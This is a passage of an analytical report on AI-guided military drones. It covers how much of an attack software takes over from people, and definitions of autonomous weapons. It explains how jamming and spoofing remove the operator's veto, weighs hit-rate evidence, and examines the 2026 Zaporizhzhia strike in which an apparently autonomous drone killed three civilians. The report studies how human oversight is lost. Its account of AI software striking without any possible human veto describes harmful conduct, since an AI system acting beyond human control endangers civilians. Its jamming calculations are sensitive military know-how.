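# Human oversight and unintended harm in AI-guided military drones

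## What is an AI-guided drone, and what can a human control in its attack?

An AI-guided drone is an armed uncrewed aircraft whose onboard software does at least one of four jobs: navigating, recognising targets, tracking them, or selecting the one to strike. The aircraft range from small quadcopters carrying an explosive charge to loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it. In the older arrangement, a remote pilot watches a video feed and sends commands by radio. Jamming overwhelms the radio signal with noise, which gives armies a reason to hand some of the pilot's work to the aircraft. A former Pentagon official argued in War on the Rocks that the war in Ukraine had shown AI-enabled weapons to be necessary because of jamming.

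AI-guided drones vary widely in how much of the work they take over from people, and talk of "killer robots" tends to obscure this variation. Dividing a single attack into steps makes the differences easier to see.

### The steps of an attack

Suppose a crew wants to destroy an armoured vehicle a few kilometres behind the enemy's front line. A commander first decides whether an attack is worth making and what sort of object to target. Software can help by ranking candidate targets, though it usually runs on a computer at headquarters, separate from the drone. Someone then chooses the area and time for the attack, such as a stretch of road between two villages for the next half hour. A pilot can steer the drone there by video, or software can follow a planned route, using satellite positioning or comparing the ground below with stored images.

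Once the drone is over the area, a human searches by panning the camera and looking, while a program scans each frame for shapes that resemble its training images. When an object turns up, the person or program has to recognise it, which means working out what it is. A person can use context, such as a vehicle sitting in a repair yard or its crew climbing out with their hands up. A recognition program typically labels part of the image and scores how well the label matches it.

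Selection is the step after recognition. Once four objects on a road have been recognized as tanks, selection means deciding which one the drone should hit, or that it should hit none of them.

During the approach, the pilot or the software keeps the target in view and steers towards it. A tracking program does this by finding the same patch of image in each new frame and correcting the course. Until the warhead goes off, a person with a working link and enough time could still turn the drone away. The last step is to assess what the drone hit. A one-way drone's camera is destroyed in the strike, so the crew needs a second drone or some other source to find out.

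### Three kinds of drone

The steps separate three kinds of drone, according to where the human's part ends.

| Step | Remotely piloted | Terminal guidance | Autonomous target selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decide to attack | Human | Human | Human |
| Choose the area | Human | Human | Human |
| Navigate | Human, often with an autopilot | Human or software | Software |
| Search | Human | Human, sometimes with software prompts | Software |
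| Recognise | Human | Human, sometimes with software prompts | Software |
| Select | Human | Human | Software, under rules from before launch |
| Approach | Human | Software | Software |
| Strike | Human | Software, unless a human with a link calls it off | Software, unless a human with a link calls it off |
| Assess | Human | Human, if any sensor recorded the impact | Human, if any sensor recorded the impact |

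A remotely piloted drone needs its control link from take-off to impact. It counts as AI-guided only if software takes on one of the four jobs, for instance by flying the route between the pilot's commands.

With terminal guidance, the operator marks a target on the screen, such as a vehicle, and the software flies the drone for the last part of the attack. The link to the drone has to hold only until the operator has marked the target. After that, the operator may see nothing more, and the drone will not change course if a child walks up to the vehicle in the final seconds.

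When a drone selects its own targets, the crew can make no further choices after launch unless it still has a communications link to the drone. Before launch, the crew sets a type of target, an area and perhaps a time limit, and the drone strikes whatever fits. Target selection is then more or less recognition plus a rule, such as "dive at the first object that scores above the threshold". Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, describes the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that detects and destroys a certain type of radar, as arguably an early case. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes a report of more recent weapons that needed no data connection to an operator, which the report called a "fire, forget and find" capability.

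The second and third kinds are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American forces, calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. So the same drone with the same software could be semi-autonomous when the crew sends it after a column they have spotted, and autonomous when they send it after any tank of a given model.

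The directive also classes as semi-autonomous some homing munitions that lock on only after launch. To qualify, they must be used with tactics that maximise the chance that only the chosen targets are in view when the sensor switches on. A human selects the target, but the weapon strikes what its sensor finds, so it hits the chosen target only if the crew correctly predicted what would be there.

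Outsiders often cannot tell from a piece of wreckage which kind of attack took place. Anews noted in a report on the UN weapons talks that public information does not always establish how far humans took part in a strike.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most of the debate refers to a definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of armed conflict and promotes the law of war. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapon systems as those that "select and engage" (apply force to) one or more targets "without human intervention". "Without human intervention" means that after a person activates the weapon, the strike is triggered when information from its sensors matches a "target profile", a generalised description such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type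 of military vehicle. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which specific person or object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

This definition does not require AI. A landmine qualifies because a footstep triggers it and nobody approves the explosion. The definition also leaves out much of what AI does in drones, since the ICRC excludes weapons whose autonomy is limited to navigation or to locking on to a target that a human has already defined. A drone with terminal guidance therefore falls outside the definition, even though its operator may see as little in the last seconds as the crew of an autonomous one. This is a gap for anyone interested in oversight, and it is why "AI-guided drone" and "autonomous weapon" are not interchangeable.

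The US Department of Defense similarly defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Its definition includes weapons that an operator can override, but its directive does not apply to mines, which the Red Cross counts as autonomous weapons.

Despite this agreement, the meaning of the central verb, "select", is unclear. Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, asks in the Future of Life Institute's *Problem Defining Autonomous Weapons* whether it means anything more than "detect". If a missile selects a target by homing in on whatever its sensor picks up, then autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War, as Horowitz observes.

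Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, trace much of the disagreement over definitions to the different purposes they serve. They call the Red Cross and American wording the "standard" view and find it too broad for most uses, because it groups landmines, missile-defence systems and drones together. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) also notes that the predominant definition covers mundane weapons that are decades old. "Demanding" definitions instead require something closer to agency. One philosophical version requires the system to be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. British doctrine of 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It also said that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood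 think the definition was written to make that statement possible, which seems right because hardly any machine in 2017 could have met it. The Ministry of Defence has since softened the wording.

A state that expects a treaty to restrict "autonomous weapons" has an interest in how the term is defined, and more than a decade of treaty talks has produced no binding rules. The UN expert group's 2026 wording follows the standard view but covers only lethal systems, those capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood object that this excludes very little, since even a system that shoots down missiles can kill people with falling debris. Definitions are also still debated in Washington. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the existing terms over replacing them.

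For drones, the standard view is the more useful of the two because it depends on a single step, selection, which investigators can at least ask about in a particular attack. No investigator could establish whether the aircraft understood higher-level intent.

### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and officials often describe human control with three phrases. A human is *in the loop* if the weapon cannot strike until the human approves. A human is *on the loop* if the weapon will strike unless the human vetoes it. A human who can do neither is *out of the loop*. Horowitz describes a ship's defensive gun that can switch between the first two. Normally an operator picks out incoming missiles and fires at them. When too many arrive at once, the operator turns on an automatic mode in which the computer targets and fires, but the operator can still switch it off.

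These phrases describe what a human has the power to do, but not what the human knows. The AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile also discussed in Horowitz, shows the difference. The pilot usually launches it at an aircraft too far away to see, relying on long-range radar data, and the missile then finds its target with its own navigation and radar. The pilot is in the loop because the missile launches only if the pilot decides to fire, but the pilot has seen only radar data. If that data is wrong about what the aircraft is, the pilot's approval will not correct the error.

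Suppose two drone operators, like the pilot, must approve each strike. One has watched a vehicle for ten minutes through a sharp camera. The other gets two seconds of broken video and a box that the software has drawn around a grey smudge. All three cases satisfy a rule that requires a human in the loop, but the rule gives the people targeted very different amounts of protection.

A human "on the loop" can veto an attack only with a working link and enough time to act. If the enemy jams the link and the weapon continues its mission, it is no longer supervised, even though its software hasn't changed. According to the ICRC, a human operator supervises almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time, many of them are fixed in place, and most operate where there are no civilians. A drone searching for targets over a contested town while its link is jammed meets none of these conditions.

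Usage is also drifting. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes American targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. The doctrine explains "human in the loop" as a system in which a human "initiates actions", and foresees a move to systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". Asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The doctrine uses the phrase for whoever starts the action. The official used it for a human presence at certain decisions, and did not say which decisions are critical. A reader who meets the phrase in an official statement should ask which step of the attack it refers to. (What would make human control *meaningful*, as many states and campaigners demand, is a further dispute.)

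### Three rules from the law of war

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, applies to drones as it does to any other weapon. Three of its rules are most relevant to understanding how an attack can go wrong.

*Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only combatants and military objects. It also protects fighters who are wounded or surrendering. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. *Precautions* are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as checking that the target is what it seems to be, choosing a less harmful method, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to be different.

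All three require a judgement about particular circumstances, which the ICRC insists only humans can make. A remote pilot can keep making that judgement until impact, but the user of an autonomous weapon cannot. The ICRC therefore treats the attack as beginning at activation, though it acknowledges that others place the start at a different point. On its reading, the commander must consider at activation every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in the area and for as long as it stays active.

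### Unintended harm

Unintended harm is death, injury or damage that the people who launched the attack did not aim to cause and had not foreseen and accepted. This excludes deliberate attacks on civilians, as well as civilian harm that the attackers expected and accepted when striking another target.

One kind of harm is a deliberate attack on a civilian. If an operator sees a civilian on a bicycle and steers the drone into him, the operator has full control of the drone and is committing a crime. Better recognition software or a stronger link to the drone would not prevent this.

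The other is incidental harm that the attacker foresaw and accepted. Suppose the commander knows the armoured vehicle is parked beside an occupied house, weighs the risk to the people inside and orders the strike anyway. Whether the strike was lawful depends on proportionality, but the commander foresaw the deaths in the house either way.

Harm is unintended when the tracker slips from the armoured vehicle to the ambulance behind it, or when the program labels a tractor as a tank. Unintended harm can also happen when the weapon works as designed. Horowitz points out that a Harpy will destroy the radar it targets whether that radar stands on a military base or on the roof of a school. If the crew did not know about the school, the harm to it is unintended.

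The closest official term to "unintended harm" is the Department of Defense's "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. It includes collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The term is slightly wider than unintended harm, because an attacker can foresee excessive damage and go ahead anyway.

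Harm is harder to classify as unintended when the error rate is known in advance. The directive calls for reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and states explicitly that this does not mean the lowest possible risk. In a hypothetical example, a commander launches fifty drones, knowing from tests that one in fifty picks the wrong object. The commander should expect about one wrong strike, but can't know where or whom it will hit. That strike still counts as unintended harm because nobody chose or foresaw its particular victim. But the commander deliberately accepted the error rate before launch, when no jammer could interfere.

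## How does electronic warfare remove the operator from an attack?

Once the drone is launched, a human can influence the attack only through the control link, the radio or cable connection that carries commands to the drone and video back to the operator. Electronic warfare uses radio energy to block, deceive or locate an opponent's communications, navigation and sensors. Its simplest form is jamming, which overwhelms the link's signal with noise. Jamming tends to work best in the last part of the flight, which is also when the camera is close enough for an operator to notice that something is wrong.

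### Why the link fails near the target

Radio power thins out as it spreads. At twice the distance from a transmitter, the same power covers four times the area, so a receiver picks up a quarter as much. A drone under jamming receives the operator's signal and the jammer's noise together, and the textbook ratio of noise to signal is:

J/S = (P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)²

P_J and P_S are the power of the jammer and of the operator's transmitter, and d_J and d_S are their distances from the drone. The formula assumes equal antennas and free space, meaning nothing stands between either transmitter and the drone.

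If an operator's 1-watt transmitter and a 10-watt jammer are both 5 km from the drone, the noise the drone receives is 10 times as strong as the signal. Moving the same jammer to 500 m from the drone, a tenth of the distance, multiplies the noise by 10 squared, or 100, making it 1,000 times as strong as the signal. To get back to a ratio of 10, the operator would need a 100-watt transmitter, which would also be easier for the enemy to locate. Radios differ in how much noise they can tolerate, but a link that works at a ratio of 10 may well fail at 1,000.

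The ratio rises during every attack because the drone flies away from its operator and towards a target that may have a jammer beside it. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 m around a valuable asset. Larger Russian systems, powered by large generators, cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones, according to the commander of Ukraine's drone forces.

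Jammers can be positioned away from the target. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, an assessment for the Institute for the Study of War, Stepanenko (2025) cites the head of a Ukrainian drone company, who complained that Russian forces had placed jammers along the front line and that his drones had trouble keeping a connection from launch onwards. In that case, the operator may lose contact with the drone long before anyone has seen a target.

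The calculation above covers commands sent to the drone. Video goes from the drone to the operator, whose receiver is far from a jammer beside the target. With a 1-watt video transmitter on the drone and the jammer 5.5 km from the operator, the same formula gives a ratio of about 8. So the operator might still see the drone's approach briefly after losing the ability to change it.

The link can also fail without any jamming. Hills, buildings and trees block radio signals, and a drone has to descend to hit something on the ground. If a row of trees 15 m high stands 200 m short of a target 5 km away, an operator whose antenna is near the ground loses the direct path to the drone once it drops below about 16 m. A second drone can help by relaying the signal from higher up, but CSIS found that relays are not always available or reliable at the front.

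### How spoofing differs

Spoofing gives a receiver false signals instead of drowning out the real ones. A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. A spoofer imitates those signals with false timing, so the receiver computes the wrong position.

If jamming blocks a receiver's signal, the receiver stops producing a position, and the operator or the software can react. Under successful spoofing, it keeps producing positions that look normal, so the operator's screen may not show that the drone is over the wrong village.

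Both kinds of interference can affect satellite navigation from far away because the satellites are more than 20,000 km from the drone. A hostile transmitter 20 km from the drone is a thousand times closer, so at equal power its signal would be about a million times stronger when it reached the drone.

Jamming the control link prevents the operator from intervening. Spoofing can leave that link intact and still defeat a limit the crew set before launch. A drone ordered to stay inside a certain area relies on its own computed position, so if that position is wrong, it can leave the area without detecting that it has.

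### What each response leaves to the operator

Armies have answered electronic warfare in several ways, and these differ a great deal in how much of the attack stays in human hands.

| Response | What it protects | Who picks the target | When a human can still call off the strike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardened radio | The control link, up to a point | Human | While the link holds |
| Fibre-optic cable | The control link | Human | Until just before impact, unless the cable breaks |
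| Terrain matching | Navigation | Human or software | Only if a separate link works |
| Terminal guidance | The final approach | Human | While the link holds, perhaps only until lock-on |
| Autonomous target selection | Search, selection and approach | Software | Only if a link works |

Hardened radios resist jamming better, for instance by switching to a frequency that the jammer has left clear. The American manufacturer Skydio told CSIS that one of its older drones used fixed frequencies and did badly against Russian jamming, which damaged the company's reputation in Ukraine. While a hardened radio works, the operator's role stays the same. But signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer near the target still has an advantage over a distant operator, and a better radio mostly delays the loss of the link until nearer the end of the flight.

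A fibre-optic drone does not need a radio link, because commands and video travel through a glass cable, thinner than fishing line, that it unrolls. Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* reports that these drones have a range of over 30 km and provide a very clear picture, and that one Ukrainian model reaches about 40 km. Russia first used them in large numbers in August 2024, in its Kursk region, where the Ukrainian force depended on a single supply road.

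An officer of Ukraine's Azov brigade told 24 Канал's *Не на оптоволокні* (a Ukrainian news report from May 2026) that fibre-optic drones climb less easily, fly more slowly and have less range than radio-controlled ones, and that the cable can snap. But they do well where the terrain blocks radio. Fibre is the most reassuring of the five responses for anyone concerned with oversight, because the operator sees the target almost until impact and can turn the drone away.

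War on the Rocks published an argument that jamming makes AI-enabled weapons necessary. Within 30 or 40 km of the crew, though, an army can keep a human in control all the way to the target by using a fibre-optic cable. Jamming still makes AI-enabled drones useful at that range, since a drone without a cable can carry a heavier charge or fly faster. The case for necessity is much stronger at 200 km, where no such cable reaches.

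Terrain matching replaces satellite navigation. According to a Ukrainian defence ministry account from June 2026 in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, a camera scans roads, rivers and the shape of the land, and software compares them with stored satellite images to locate the drone. This gets the drone to the area without an operator or a satellite, but it doesn't determine who picks the target. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, flies parts of its route on its own, but CSIS reports that its final approach was still mainly manual. One operator described receiving a 15-to-20-page plan for each mission that laid out the flight minute by minute. Such an attack can involve a lot of human judgement, but most of it comes before take-off.

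The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated a terminal-guidance system to CSIS. In it, the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around a truck, and software takes over, with one program tracking the truck in the image and another flying the drone. The drone can lock on from outside the jammed zone and then fly into it. If the link survives, some systems let the pilot make small corrections. CSIS fairly describes Ukrainian practice as keeping a human in the loop for engagement decisions, because a person decides to strike. The same study also fairly describes drones that lock on and continue "without a human in the loop", which refers to the approach after that decision.

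A drone that selects its own targets doesn't need a link to its operator, even before anyone has seen the target. In the ministry's account of its longer-range strikes, the operator flies the drone to a chosen grid square. Onboard software then takes over, searches for military equipment it was trained to recognise, and marks a valid target itself. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, from September 2026, describes the same division of labour and warns that an error could make a drone left to fly 200 km alone a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

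A drone that loses its link doesn't have to strike. Matthew Corbett, a US Army officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes a reconnaissance drone that, when jamming cuts it off, reverts to tasks its crew set before launch. It searches the assigned areas, records what it finds, and then flies back towards the place where it lost contact to report and get new orders. The target may have moved by the time a human decides. This approach also needs a drone that can return, which a crew might be reluctant to insist on for a cheap one-way weapon. Still, an army chooses whether to program its drones to continue an attack after losing contact.

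### The time without a veto

The time without a veto runs from the last moment a human could call off the strike until impact. If the link fails as soon as the drone locks on, this time is the lock-on distance divided by the drone's speed towards the target. A drone that locks on 500 m from its target and approaches it at 20 m/s (72 km/h) takes 25 seconds to hit it. In that time, an adult walking at a normal pace covers about 35 m, enough to leave a house and reach a vehicle parked across the road.

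The 25-second figure depends heavily on when the drone loses its link. If the link holds until the drone enters a jammed zone with a radius of 200 to 300 metres, the figure drops to 10 to 15 seconds. If the target is driving away at 10 metres per second, the drone closes the gap at half its speed, and the 25 seconds become 50.

Even with a working link, an operator can't intervene in the last moments before impact. Operators at the front told CSIS of signal delays of two to three seconds, in which a drone flying at 20 m/s covers 40 to 60 m. If a child runs up to the vehicle in the last two seconds, the drone will have hit by the time the operator sees it.

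Better recognition software lengthens the interval between lock-on and impact. CSIS reports that the distance at which software can recognise and lock onto targets has grown from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions. At 20 metres per second, a drone takes 50 seconds to reach a target from 1 km and 100 seconds from 2 km. Locking on from further away gives the crew a better chance of getting through the jamming, but it has to commit to the target earlier. A careful crew with a working link could wait to lock on, but expecting to lose the link at any moment gives it a strong reason to lock on early.

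For a drone that selects its own targets, the period without a veto begins at the last contact with the operator. If the drone searches a grid square for ten minutes after the link drops, the operator cannot veto an attack for at least those ten minutes and has not seen the target beforehand.

### How often terminal guidance hits

Armies accept this loss of control because drones with terminal guidance are supposed to hit their targets far more often. The same CSIS study reports that autonomous navigation, including guidance in the final approach, raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%.

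CSIS gathered these figures through dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Several interviewees from different organisations agreed that the numbers were right. Their agreement is some evidence, since the people who fly these drones every day have a fair idea of how often they miss. But nobody tested guided and unguided drones against the same targets under the same jamming, and some interviewees sell the guidance systems.

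The baseline also varies. Elsewhere in the study, operators put the success rate of most small drones at 10–15%, and that of highly skilled pilots at 30–50%. A rate of 70–80% is 1.4 to 2.7 times that of the skilled pilots, well short of the three- to fourfold improvement in the study's headline finding. So the gain probably comes partly from defeating jamming and partly from making up for pilots' inexperience. An army short of trained people will value both, but only the first concerns electronic warfare.

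A "hit" is also loosely defined. The systems aim for what operators call a "reasonable radius", so that they are likely to hit a tank or trench somewhere. The figures measure whether drones reached their targets, but not where the remaining 20–30% came down or who was near the successful strikes, so a higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean less unintended harm.

In a much more sceptical assessment from June 2025, Stepanenko concluded that neither side had used AI drones at scale. She cited a Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing machine vision for almost two years and called the technology "raw". He said that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets at 500 m, the drones had trouble following moving targets, and crews struggled to get quadcopters within range. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet drone lock onto an armoured vehicle, then swerve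 at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Both armies had turned to fibre-optic drones instead.

The two reports may be describing different equipment, which could explain why one has software recognising targets at 1 km on average while the other has cameras failing at 500 m. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard says in *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) that lock-on often depends on how many pixels the target fills. A good digital camera on a fixed-wing aircraft and a cheap analogue one on a quadcopter could easily differ by a factor of two. I expect the CSIS average to lean towards the better systems, since CSIS interviewed their makers, among others.

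A trial from September 2026 provides firmer evidence. Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* reports that seven companies had to fly a drone 2 km, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 m, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each company needed two hits in up to three attempts, and six passed. At least some manufacturers can therefore now do what Stepanenko's source said could not be done in 2025.

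The trial doesn't confirm the 70–80% figure, though. A drone that hits 60% of the time would pass a two-out-of-three test about 65% of the time, and if all seven drones had that hit rate, six or more would pass in nearly a quarter of such trials. The published criteria also don't include jamming, decoys or nearby civilian vehicles.

### How common each type is

Fibre-optic and radio-controlled drones, both with a human at the controls, seem to make up most of the drones at the front. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now account for 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, though the Guard is only one branch of the Ukrainian forces and may not be typical. The Azov officer estimated in May that Russian radio-controlled drones were still more common than fibre-optic ones in his sector, near Dobropillia, but said fibre-optic drones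 are harder to count because his troops mostly find them after destroying them or from the cable they leave behind. Russia is also expanding its use of fibre-optic drones, according to an adviser to Ukraine's president who saw more of them in several sectors (NV, *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming*, 2026).

Use of terminal guidance is growing from a small base. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the roughly 2 million it built that year. Successful AI-guided strikes rose tenfold from January to September 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. The ministry gave no starting number, so the absolute increase is unknown.

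The ministry also counted more than 1 million verified targets hit by Ukrainian drone units between January and July, as the Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение reported in *Безпілотники перетнули позначку в мільйон уражених цілей від початку року*. That is around 150,000 a month, so even 20,000 AI-guided hits a month would be a minority.

A defence source told Janes (2026), the military publisher, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, and that most Hornet strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet flies more than 200 km, well beyond the reach of any cable. If the source is right, more than 5,000 strikes in a single summer relied on software for part of the attack. That is on the order of 1% of the Ukrainian drone hits the ministry counted over a similar period, though the comparison is rough because one figure counts weapons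 used and the other counts targets hit. The estimate also rests on one unnamed source, and "guidance and targeting" could mean either that the software followed a target a human had marked or that it found the target itself.

The developers and soldiers whom Euromaidan Press interviewed in 2026 broadly supported this account. A drone developer for the National Guard said that both sides had autonomous capability but that it was "not widely employed", and he expected adoption to grow over the next 18 months. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces said that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets in battlefield tests that good pilots could see. Stepanenko's view had shifted somewhat since 2025. She told the same outlet that both sides were increasingly using machine vision, with Russian drones pursuing targets that an operator had set, but that automatic decision-making was still missing.

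Experts disagree about whether drones that choose their own targets have entered combat. The interviewees thought that nobody had yet made such a system work reliably at scale. Kateryna Bondar's 2025 CSIS study found no full autonomy on the battlefield, but her later report, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Part of her evidence is a Ukrainian technical analysis, which found that intercepted aircraft had enough onboard computing power to run recognition software but lacked the communication parts an operator would need to control them. Bondar and the interviewees could both be right if the V2U is rare or unreliable. If the analysis is correct, a V2U's crew cannot call it back after launch, even when nobody is jamming.

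## What is known about attacks in which drones chose their own targets?

Most of the public evidence that drones have picked their own targets in combat comes from Libya in 2020, the front near Bakhmut in 2023 or 2024, and Russian-occupied Crimea and the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in 2026. Zaporizhzhia is the only one of these places with named victims and hardware that journalists could photograph.

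### The strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city about 14 km from the front line. It hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, Bubynets tried to run as the drone came down, and died after reaching hospital. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* describes the building as an apartment block with people sheltering below it.

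The drone was a Molniya, a mass-produced Russian fixed-wing aircraft that looks like a large model aeroplane. For seven weeks the attack seemed to be an ordinary Russian drone strike. Then Kramer (2026) reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times article, that no human had piloted the drone. His sources were Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city.

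According to them, Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Once it got close, onboard software chose the point to hit, "most likely" the propane tanks, because its makers had trained it to recognise such tanks. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

The drone flew in a group of about six. Ukrainian officials say that none of them emitted radio signals and that Russia launched them in waves, as it had in other trials of autonomous AI. Russia had been testing AI-guided Molniyas since May. Three days before the deaths, Levytska (2026), in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, quoted Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, as saying that the Russians were now using the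 autonomous version in Zaporizhzhia "en masse". The claim of autonomy was therefore not made up afterwards to explain the deaths.

### What each clue rules out

Investigators have to distinguish a drone that selected its own target from several other kinds whose wreckage looks much the same. A pilot might have steered the drone by fibre-optic cable, it might have followed a fixed route to a set of coordinates, or its software might have tracked an object that a human had already marked.

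| Reported clue | What it makes unlikely | What it still allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No antenna and no radio signal | A pilot on a radio link | A pilot on a cable, a fixed route, or selection by software |
| Only a camera and a computer on board | A pilot on a cable | A fixed route or selection by software |
| A powerful image-processing computer | A simple autopilot | Navigation by camera, tracking of a marked object, or selection by software |
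| Stored images of the terrain | Navigation by satellite alone | A fixed route or selection by software |
| Code that lists types of target | A computer used only for navigation | Software that had found no target by the time of the crash |

It is worth checking for a cable because Russia also flies fibre-optic Molniyas, which emit no radio signals either, and Zaporizhzhia is within range of their cables. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes an intercepted AI Molniya that carried only a camera and an onboard computer, which would rule out a cable on that aircraft. The published accounts of the fatal drone don't mention whether anyone looked for a cable.

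The computers are Nvidia Jetson Orins, small modules that cost a few hundred dollars and run image-recognition software without connecting to anything else. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă”*, a Romanian version of the Times report, notes that a missing antenna would not in itself show that a drone chose its target, since the drone could be following a preset route. It adds that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip.

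Terrain matching also needs a computer, which weakens that argument. The investigators say they found terrain images on the module, so it was evidently used at least partly for navigation. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, had earlier reported that some Molniyas used machine vision to stay on course when they lost the radio link at low altitude. Ukrainian intelligence also found an Orin in a Russian cruise missile, the S-71M. It could be helping with terminal guidance there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*.

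Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Times that the Nvidia module "is the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, though the code on it seems to be stronger evidence than the hardware. Ukrainian officials say that the module was not encrypted, so they could read which types of object, including propane tanks, the makers had trained the drone to recognise and attack. A program that only navigates would have little use for such a list. But the public has only the officials' description of the code, so outsiders can't check whether the software chose among targets or only tracked one that a human had supplied.

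It is also unclear which drones the evidence came from. The Times's reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode and photographed the modules inside. Rzeczpospolita says these drones were from earlier attacks. Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that the modules were Jetson Orins, but this does not establish what software ran on them. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the report, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the report. Kramer describes "the Nvidia chip in the Zaporizhzhia attack" as unencrypted, and Tom's Hardware says modules came from both this attack and intact drones. The Insider says the computers were in the wreckage of other drones. If The Insider is right, the readable code is evidence about the type of drone, and the link to the fatal drone depends on that drone's missing antenna, its radio silence and the other drones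 it flew with.

Russia almost certainly sent Molniyas with Nvidia computers and no radio link against Zaporizhzhia. These aircraft could probably recognise types of target, but that claim depends on Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons and in keeping Western chips out of them. Their account is more credible because they let reporters photograph the hardware and send the pictures to its maker. The fatal drone was probably one of these aircraft. Nobody has shown whether its software had picked out a propane tank before it hit the wall. The phrase "most likely propane tanks" is an inference from what the software could recognise.

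Bondar called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system killed civilians, though in Rzeczpospolita's account that judgement depends on the findings being confirmed. Retellings tend to omit this condition. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says the drone "independently" selected and struck the petrol station, and calls the case one of the first "confirmed" ones. Kramer, however, reported that humans chose the station and that the drone hit a wall. The OECD labels the entry as AI-generated, but a researcher counting incidents from such a database would record that the software chose the target, even though no investigator has attributed that choice to it.

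### Did the software choose the target?

Humans chose the petrol station, and the software chose to hit a propane tank there. Whether the software chose its own target depends partly on which of the two is considered the target.

The tanks at one named petrol station could arguably count as a "specific target group" under the Pentagon's directive, which would make the drone described in headlines as fully autonomous only semi-autonomous. Under the Red Cross definition it would be autonomous, because the crew supplied only a general description of a tank.

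The two readings differ on what the drone would have done if it had passed another petrol station along the way. Its crew had chosen a type of object if it would have dived at the tanks there, and a place if its software searched only at the programmed destination. The code might show which is right, but the published descriptions of it don't.

### How much of the harm was unintended?

The crash into the building was presumably a failure. No account suggests that the Russian crew meant to hit the wall or kill the three people, and the deaths were unintended in that narrow sense.

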